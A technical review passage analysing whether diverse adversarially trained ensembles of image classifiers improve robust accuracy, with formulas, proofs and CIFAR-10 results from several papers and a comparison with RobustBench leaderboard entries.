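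The loss also forms a surface over the network's weights when the images stay fixed. To compare two networks that share an architecture but have different weights, θ₁ and θ₂, researchers compute the loss at (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. A rise in loss along this path is called a barrier, and networks with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, finds that such networks share the most important directions in their weight matrices (the top singular vectors), while networks separated by a barrier don't. Connected networks can still be far apart in weight space, so the distance between weights is a poor measure of diversity.

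A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently either. Reordering a network's neurons leaves all its predictions unchanged, but can create a barrier between the original and the reordered copy. Even two TRADES models with different initialisations would probably have a barrier between them. A better test of robust losses would be to train one network part of the way, continue with TRADES in one copy and PGD training in another, and measure the loss under attack along the path between the two copies. Two copies that both continue with TRADES would provide the baseline.

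### The ambiguity decomposition

The measures so far don't say how much a given amount of diversity should help. For ordinary predictions without an attacker, there is an exact answer, which Guo and colleagues trace to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Suppose m members predict a number, the correct value is y, and the ensemble outputs the average f̄ of the members' predictions f_j. Then

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - \bar{f})^2$$

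The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions, called the ambiguity. If the correct value is 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 1.2, the ensemble predicts their mean, 0.9. The members' average squared error is 0.10 and the ambiguity is 0.09, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.01.

This definition of diversity can be extended to attacks by replacing each error with its worst value within the perturbation set. Diversity is then the members' average worst-case loss minus the ensemble's worst-case loss. The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each member but only one for the ensemble, so diversity measures how much more vulnerable the members are separately than as an ensemble.

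Guo and colleagues prove that calculating this diversity exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks. The proof starts from a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions:

1. Build a network g in which a pixel value moved fully up means "true" and one moved fully down means "false". The network reaches its highest output only if the conditions can all hold.
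2. Add one more pixel value, z, which starts at 0. Let member 1 output the smaller of g and z, and member 2 the smaller of g and −z.
3. To push member 1 to its highest output, the attacker must raise z. For member 2, the attacker must lower z. The average of the two members can never rise above 0.

The ensemble's worst-case loss is therefore known, but the members' losses depend on whether the conditions can hold. If they can, the attacker can push either member to its highest output, but not both at once. A method that always calculated the diversity quickly could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

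### Three kinds of diversity

To get a usable formula, Guo and colleagues treat each member as linear near the picture, so that f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ. The worst squared loss then has a simple form:

$$\max_{\delta}\,(f(x+\delta) - y)^2 = \left(|f(x) - y| + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_q\right)^2$$

The measure of gradient size depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. For an L2 limit, it is the gradient's Euclidean length (q = 2), and for a limit on the change to each pixel value, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries (q = 1).

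Let A_j be member j's worst-case loss. Expanding the square for each member and for the ensemble, and subtracting, gives the ensemble's worst-case loss:

$$A_{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j A_j - D_{\mathrm{pred}} - D_{\mathrm{grad}} - D_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

$$D_{\mathrm{pred}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (f_j - \bar{f})^2$$

$$D_{\mathrm{grad}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{m}\sum_j\left(\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert_q^2 - \lVert\nabla\bar{f}\rVert_q^2\right)$$

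$$D_{\mathrm{cross}} = \frac{2\varepsilon}{m}\sum_j\left(\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert_q\,|f_j - y| - \lVert\nabla\bar{f}\rVert_q\,|\bar{f} - y|\right)$$

Prediction diversity is the original ambiguity term. Gradient diversity is large when the members' gradients partly cancel in the average. Cross diversity combines the two and depends on whether members with large gradients also have large errors. Prediction diversity dominates when ε is small, and the other two become more important as ε grows.

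More diversity in this sense isn't always better. If a member becomes more vulnerable, its longer gradient can raise gradient diversity, but it also raises the average member loss. The ensemble gains only if diversity rises by more than the average loss does.

For cross-entropy with two classes, the formula no longer has a separate term for prediction diversity. Gradient diversity uses the gradients' sizes instead of their squared sizes, and multiplies them by the probability that the ensemble gives to the wrong class under attack. This term is close to zero when the ensemble classifies an image confidently and correctly despite the attack. Cross diversity becomes the average KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction on its own worst input and each member's prediction on that member's worst input.

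Both formulas apply to ensembles that average their members' logits, which gives the same predictions as summing them. They don't cover majority voting, with which Devvrit and colleagues found a gain from mixing losses.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) studies perturbations that an attacker computes on several substitute models before trying them on an unseen target. It makes a related split between how vulnerable the substitutes are to the perturbation and how diverse they are. The paper recommends using more substitutes and more diverse ones, so diversity can help attackers as well as defenders.

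### Equal cosines, unequal losses

Guo and colleagues prove with a small example that the cosine doesn't determine the ensemble's loss, even if the members' average loss is also known. Each input is a point (u, v) in the plane. The attacker can move the input (1, 0), whose correct value is 1, by an L2 distance of up to 2. All the members are linear, so the decomposition is exact.

| | Pair 1: u + v and u − 3v | Pair 2: 1.23u + 1.99v and 1.23u − 1.99v |
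|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Members' worst-case losses | 8 and 40 | 24 and 24 |
| Average member loss | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble's worst-case loss | 8 | 7.2 |

The first ensemble outputs u − v. It has no error on the clean input, and the attacker can change its output by 2√2, for a loss of 8. The second ensemble outputs 1.23u. Its error on the clean input is 0.23, and the attacker can increase that error by 2.46, for a loss of 7.2. The second ensemble has slightly less gradient diversity, but its cross diversity makes up for that.

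The difference of 0.8 is modest, but changing the gradients' lengths can produce a larger one. Suppose both members are exactly right on the clean input, with the same cosine and average loss of 24. If their gradients are equally long, the ensemble's loss is 6.6. If one gradient is very short and the other correspondingly long, the loss approaches 12. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so it can't distinguish these ensembles.

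### The curves for CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues also measured these quantities on two CIFAR-10 classes. They independently trained small networks with two convolutional layers, combined up to 12 of them, and ran PGD attacks with limits of 8/255 per pixel value or 128/255 in L2 distance. As the ensemble grew, its loss under attack fell, while the average member loss and the average cosine between members hardly changed. Gradient diversity and cross diversity were generally larger than prediction diversity.

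They conclude that the average cosine isn't enough to describe an ensemble's diversity. The curves support this for ensembles of different sizes, but the flat cosine is what one should expect. If every new member comes from the same training procedure, a new pair is on average as aligned as an old one. The gradients can still cancel more as their number grows. For m gradients of equal length with an average cosine c, the squared length of the average gradient, relative to that of one member, is

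$$\frac{1 + (m-1)c}{m}$$

At c = 0.2, this is 0.60 for two members, 0.47 for three and 0.27 for 12. Together, the cosine and the number of members predict a fall like the one in the curves. The cosine can still be informative for comparing ensembles of the same size, such as the trios of robust models.

### What the first-order formula leaves out

The decomposition uses only the values and gradients at the clean picture, so it misses differences that appear further away. Suppose the attacker may change two numbers, u and v, both starting at 0, by an L2 distance of up to 0.9. Member 1 is right while 1 − 2u² is positive, and member 2 is right while 1 − 2v² is positive. The attacker can fool member 1 by moving u past 0.71, or member 2 by moving v past 0.71, but fooling both would require a distance of at least 1, which exceeds the limit. The members are therefore separately but not jointly vulnerable.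 The first-order formula indicates no vulnerability and no diversity, because at the start both expressions equal 1 and both gradients are zero.

A second-order formula would include curvature, but Guo and colleagues found no closed-form solution for the worst perturbation, because it involves the roots of high-degree polynomials. Devvrit and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing perturbations from attacks that recomputed the gradient at each of up to 150 steps. These perturbations reflect more of the loss surface than the gradient at the clean picture does.

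Even an accurately measured angle is weak evidence of which image content the models use. Bogun and colleagues interpret low alignment between saliency maps as meaning that different image content matters to different members. But two networks could both recognise a cat by the brightness of its ear, one using every odd pixel of the ear and the other every even pixel. Their saliency maps wouldn't overlap, so the cosine would be 0, yet darkening the whole ear could fool both.

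Yunis reports a similar problem with the weights of networks. His thesis uses a training method called projected gradient descent, which is unrelated to the PGD attack and to PGD training. The projection keeps new networks away from directions that earlier networks have used, in the hope that they will learn different features. To test the combined features, he trained a linear classifier on them using data unlike the original training data. Ensembles trained this way did not appear to do better than ensembles of networks that differed only at random, so orthogonal directions evidently need not hold different content. Training the networks to have a low CKA with one another gave a substantial improvement over the random ensembles in image classification, but no version of it did so in language modelling.

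## When does diversity fail to raise robust accuracy?

A diverse ensemble is worth building only if it beats its strongest member, a same-loss ensemble of the same size, and a single larger network that needs as much computation. In published tests, it often beats only some of these.

### When one member is much stronger than the others

Devvrit and colleagues published the accuracies of five of the best trios from their pool of seven defences. TRADES-AWP is the strongest model in that pool. In the table, the middle member is the one with the second-highest accuracy in its trio.

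| Majority vote of | Best member | Middle member | Vote | Gain over best | Gain over middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, TRADES-AWP, hypersphere embedding | 57.60% | 54.59% | 59.84% | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| TRADES-AWP, self-adaptive training, hypersphere embedding | 57.60% | 54.65% | 59.78% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| PGD training, ATES, TRADES-AWP | 57.60% | 53.93% | 59.42% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| PGD training, self-adaptive training, hypersphere embedding | 54.65% | 54.59% | 59.20% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
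| ATES, self-adaptive training, hypersphere embedding | 54.65% | 54.59% | 59.17% | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The trios with TRADES-AWP gain about 2 points over their best member, compared with about 4.5 for the trios without it. Devvrit and colleagues report the second gain as 4.34 points because they compare the vote with MART, which is the strongest of the other six defences but isn't in the trio.

The trios with TRADES-AWP are not less diverse, though, and they gain slightly more over their middle member than the other trios do. Without any diversity, a vote only matches its middle member, so the first trio in the table needs to gain 3 points from diversity just to match TRADES-AWP.

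A stronger member also improves the ensemble only slightly, because it has only one vote. The first trio is the fourth with TRADES-AWP in place of self-adaptive training. TRADES-AWP is 3 points more robust than the member it replaces, but the vote improves by only 0.64 points.

None of these five votes beats its middle member by more than 5.5 points, so in a pool like this one, a vote would probably stop being useful once its best member was 5 or 6 points ahead of the middle one. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single pool and from trios that were among the best of 35, which makes their gains look a little larger than they are.

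Unequal members are an even bigger problem when the ensemble picks one at random. With two equally likely members, the attacker succeeds half the time on any image where a perturbation can fool one member but none can fool both. Compared with always using the stronger member, the draw therefore helps only if the share of images on which each can be fooled, but not both by the same perturbation, exceeds the difference between their adversarial risks. That difference is 10.7 percentage points for TRADES-AWP and the PGD-trained model.

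### How much random initialisation already supplies

The table omits an important comparison, a same-loss ensemble of TRADES-AWP models, because the pool contains only one model of each kind. Summing the logits of three ordinary TRADES models raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points over a single model, and doing the same with MART models raised it by 0.8 points. With similar gains, three TRADES-AWP models would reach between 58.4% and 59.9%, and the upper figure is as good as the best mixed trio's. Devvrit and colleagues trained two TRADES-AWP models to compare the angles between their perturbations, but don't report an ensemble of the two.

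Dbouk and Shanbhag provide a cleaner comparison, though for randomised ensembles. They tested three ways to get the members:

- Independent training uses PGD training for every member, each from its own random initialisation. Nothing pushes the members apart.
- MRBoost is a boosting method, which means that it trains members in sequence, each to make up for weaknesses in the ones before it. It was designed for ensembles that add up their members' outputs, but here the ensemble picks one member at random.
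- BARRE is Dbouk and Shanbhag's own boosting method for randomised ensembles. The first member gets ordinary PGD training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations that target the whole ensemble, including the new member. From time to time the method also recalculates how often to pick each member.

All the ensembles for a given network share the same first member and were tested against the ARC attack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The last column shows how much of BARRE's gain over a single model is also achieved by training the members independently, with no effort to make them complementary.

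| Network and number of members | Dataset | One model | Independent | BARRE | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five | CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 71% |
| MobileNetV1, five | CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 91% |
| ResNet-18, four | CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 79% |
| ResNet-20, five | CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.11% | 57% |
| MobileNetV1, five | CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 27.53% | 56% |
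| ResNet-18, four | CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 26.93% | 93% |

Random initialisation accounts for more than half of the gain in every row and at least 70% on CIFAR-10. In the swap experiment, if each ensemble uses the better of the two rules, 2.3 of the 3.2 points gained over a single TRADES model come without mixing losses, which is a similar share.

MRBoost did worse than independent training in two of the six cases. With MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 48.05% when all five members were equally likely to be picked. Searching for the best probabilities dropped the fifth member and raised this to 48.91%, still below the 49.57% for independent training. MRBoost's members complement one another when their outputs are added, which can leave some of them too inaccurate when used alone.

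Even the gain from random initialisation is small compared with what is theoretically possible. Suppose an attacker can break each of the four independently trained ResNet-18s on the same 51.28% of the pictures, the single model's failure rate. If no perturbation broke two of them at once, the attacker would fool the randomly picked member only a quarter as often, or 12.8% of the time. The measured figure is 48.57%, so an attacker limited to one perturbation for all four still succeeds about 95% as often as one who can choose a separate perturbation for each. This leaves little joint robustness for any method to build on. But none of these ensembles mixes robust losses, so the results don't show how much a member trained with TRADES or MART would have added.

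### Rewarding different wrong answers

Training can also reward diversity directly. Guo and colleagues turned their decomposition of ensemble loss into a training method for members that are already robust. It builds on ADP's measure of diversity in the wrong classes, but applies it to perturbed pictures instead of clean ones. For each training picture it does the following:

1. Run a PGD attack on each member separately.
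2. Record each member's class probabilities on its own perturbed picture.
3. Build a matrix A from the wrong-class probabilities, much as ADP does, and calculate the reward Γ below, where H is the entropy of the members' predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many classes.
4. Update the members to lower their ordinary PGD training losses and raise the reward.

$$\Gamma = H + \alpha \log\det(A^{\top}A)$$

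As in ADP, the determinant is largest when the columns are at right angles. Attacks then push each member towards a different wrong class, so no wrong class has enough support across the members to become the ensemble's prediction.

Without the reward, this is a same-loss ensemble of PGD-trained models, so Guo and colleagues could measure what the extra diversity adds. For eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, adding the reward raised accuracy under Auto-PGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, from 50.83% to 52.00%. The gain was 1.4 points on MNIST and about 1 point on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The CIFAR-10 gain is unlikely to be chance, because it is several times larger than the reported variation between runs.

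Under the same attack, ADP with adversarial training reached 44.19% robust accuracy, 7.8 points below the new method. Without the diversity reward, the new method still led by 6.6 points. Most of its improvement over ADP therefore comes from how Guo and colleagues trained the ensemble members, and little from diversity.

The ablation (a comparison with one component removed) also uses no attack stronger than Auto-PGD. The full method's accuracy falls from 52.00% to 47.88% under AutoAttack, while that of ADP with adversarial training falls by only 2 points. Rewarding spread-out probabilities could make an ensemble harder for an attack to search without making it more robust to the same degree, so some of the 1.2-point gain might disappear under AutoAttack. Testing the ensemble without the reward under AutoAttack would show whether it does.

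Gains on CIFAR-10 may be limited because each picture has only nine wrong classes, so eight members can be mutually at right angles only if nearly every one has a single wrong class of its own. Given a picture of a cat, some member would have to confuse it only with a ship. A network that has learned useful features will probably confuse a cat with a dog more easily, and forcing it to do otherwise could reduce its accuracy. Guo and colleagues show that the reward leads members to more distinct wrong classes on the two simpler datasets, but they don't show this for CIFAR-10.

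### Concentrating on the deciding vote

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), which uses disagreement between members to find the pictures that matter most, instead of rewarding it. If members b and c disagree about a picture, member a's prediction determines the result, so member a's training should focus most on that picture.

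The attack during training targets the members' averaged probabilities. Let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that members b and c give to the correct class, and let x̂ be the perturbed picture. Member a's loss is then

$$\mathrm{CE} + \lambda\, e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\lVert f_a(x)-y\rVert^2 + \mu\, e^{\mu|h_b(\hat{x})-h_c(\hat{x})|}\,\lVert f_a(\hat{x})-f_a(x)\rVert^2$$

CE is cross-entropy on the perturbed picture. The middle term penalises errors on the clean picture, and the last term penalises any change in a's output between the clean picture and the perturbed one. If μ = 5 and b and c give a picture probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, that picture gets about 12 times as much weight in the last term as one on which they agree.

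With three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, λ = 1 and μ = 5, CEAT reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031. Li and colleagues retrained six earlier methods for comparison, which ranged from 34.70% for GAL to 47.71% for FASTEN. On CIFAR-100, CEAT reached 27.72% and the best earlier method 22.32%. The lead depends on the weights λ and μ. On CIFAR-10, setting λ = 5 and μ = 1 raised CEAT's clean accuracy to 89.14% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.74%, slightly below FASTEN's.

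The ablation shows where the gain comes from. It uses a 20-step PGD attack:

| Terms added to cross-entropy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.51% | 56.36% |
| Penalty on changed output, same weight for every picture | 83.11% | 59.74% |
| Penalty on changed output, weighted by disagreement | 83.98% | 60.48% |
| Both penalties, same weight for every picture | 85.32% | 58.43% |
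| Both penalties, weighted by disagreement | 85.74% | 59.25% |

Weighting by disagreement adds 0.7 or 0.8 points. The unweighted penalty on changed output adds 3.4 points, although it does not depend on the other members. It resembles the divergence term in TRADES, so most of the robustness gain seems to come from giving each member a different robust loss. Under this attack, the plain version in the first row also beats all six earlier methods, the best of which reached 51.44%.

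Li and colleagues report no ablation under AutoAttack. When they raised μ, accuracy rose under the weaker attacks but fell slightly under the C&W attack and AutoAttack. The weighted penalty may therefore raise accuracy less under strong attacks than the table suggests.

The absolute figures are also surprisingly high for such small networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's independently trained ResNet-20s had 73.90% clean accuracy, compared with 85.51% for the plain ensemble here. The networks may be wider than the usual ResNet-20, or the training may be much better. Either would make it unsafe to conclude that CEAT with three members beats Guo and colleagues' method with eight. Adding a fourth ResNet-20 or using three networks of different depths raised CEAT's AutoAttack accuracy to about 53%, but both changes made the ensemble larger.

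### One larger network instead

An ensemble that runs all its members needs several times the computation of one member. Dbouk and Shanbhag argue that a larger single network, adversarially trained and using the same computation, could match the best boosted ensembles, which would make boosting pointless for anyone who cares about efficiency. Their results allow two comparisons at nearly equal computation, measured in arithmetic operations per picture. The ensembles use MRBoost with its normal rule, so every member runs on every picture.

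| Operations per picture | One larger network | Four boosted smaller networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31–0.32 billion | MobileNetV1: 46.22% | ResNet-20: 46.34% |
| 1.1–1.2 billion | ResNet-18: 48.72% | MobileNetV1: 49.36% |

The ensembles are ahead by 0.1 and 0.6 points, so "match" is about right. The single networks' clean accuracy is 2.1 and 0.8 points higher. These comparisons change the architecture as well as the size, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of size.

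Boosting also reaches its limit quickly. For ResNet-18, the second member adds 2 points of robust accuracy, the third adds 1.4 and the fourth adds nothing. A randomised BARRE ensemble of four reaches 52.13%, almost the same as the boosted ensemble's 52.15%, and runs only one network per image. This saves most of the computation in use, but the developer still has to train and store four networks.

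Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, held size constant more carefully. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and compared two networks with a single wider one that had roughly the same number of parameters as the pair. The ensembles averaged their members' probabilities. They attacked each with 500 steps at 8/255, using PGD and a simpler variant that follows only the gradient's sign:

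| Defence | PGD, 500 steps | Sign of the gradient, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 44% | 46% |
| One network of double size | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 47% | 49% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 52% | 55% |

Two separately trained networks are no better than a single network of twice the size under PGD, and 2 points better under the other attack. Joint training does much better. At every step, it attacks the averaged prediction and updates both networks to make the average right, even if the networks are not each right on their own.

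In a jointly trained ensemble of four, the members' clean accuracies ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, and their robust accuracies from 23.7% to 43.9%. The ensemble's robust accuracy was 49.7% under the strongest attack, 5.8 points above its best member's, so inequality is less of a problem when members train together and the ensemble averages their outputs. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, but they didn't test this.

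The advantage of joint training may be smaller than 5 points, because the study did not test the pair against the strongest attack. That attack lowered the accuracy of the ensemble of four by more than 2 points from its 52% under 20-step PGD. The study also predates AutoAttack. Mixed-loss ensembles normally train their members separately, and separate training gave no gain over a larger network under PGD.

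### Where 59.8% stands now

Devvrit and colleagues presented their best trio's 59.84% as the state of the art for CIFAR-10 models trained without additional data. The RobustBench leaderboard for perturbations of up to 8/255 has since moved far beyond it. In April 2026 its leading entries were:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
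| 2 | The same model with MeanSparse, a change made after training | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, an ensemble of two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so it may lag behind newer work.

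At face value, the trio's 59.84% would now rank 34th on the leaderboard. But the trio faced an easier test, with a slightly smaller perturbation radius and a shortened AutoAttack. Six of the seven defences in the pool also appear on the leaderboard in a version without extra data, where they score 0.9 to 3.2 points lower than Devvrit and colleagues measured, with a median difference of 1.4 points. Subtracting that median from the trio's score gives about 58.4%.

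This is nearly the same as the best entry trained without extra or synthetic images, a WideResNet-34-20 with 58.09%. So the progress since 2020 has come mainly from data. A WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10 reaches 57.14%, while the fifth-placed model, with a network of the same size, reaches 70.69%. The training methods differ too, but no published gain from diversity is close to 13.5 points.

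MixedNUTS, the highest-ranked ensemble, uses diversity to improve clean accuracy rather than robust accuracy. It combines a robust network with one that is very accurate on clean images. The robust network appears to be the fifth-ranked model, or one very like it. Compared with that model, the ensemble gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1 point of robust accuracy.

### The case for combining ready-made models

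The comparison with a larger network assumes that the developer starts with no trained models. Devvrit and colleagues considered the case where several robust models already exist and the developer must decide whether to combine them. *RobustBench* describes a software library that gives access to more than 80 robust models through one interface. Voting uses only the models' predicted labels, so they can have any architecture and any robust loss, and the developer doesn't need to train anything. The developer still has to run the attacks needed to choose the members, and then run three networks instead of one.

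Larger networks are also less attractive without extra training data. Three methods on the leaderboard were used to train both a WideResNet-34-10 and a WideResNet-34-20 without extra data. The second network is twice as wide and has roughly four times as many parameters, but it is only 0.7 to 0.8 points more robust in each case. The best trios in the 2020 pool gained 1.8 to 4.6 points over their best members with three times the computation. Voting would still compare well if a stronger attack on the votes removed a point or so. With 300 million synthetic images, however, the step from third place to first on the leaderboard adds 2.1 points, so larger networks help more when there is enough data to train them.

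A developer could try the same thing with the models now in first, third and fourth place. To improve on the best of them, their vote would have to beat the middle model, at 71.59%, by more than 2.1 points. Every trio in the table from 2020 beat its middle member by at least 4.6 points. But the current first and third models come from the same paper and were both trained on 300 million synthetic images, so they may share more of their vulnerability than the 2020 models did.
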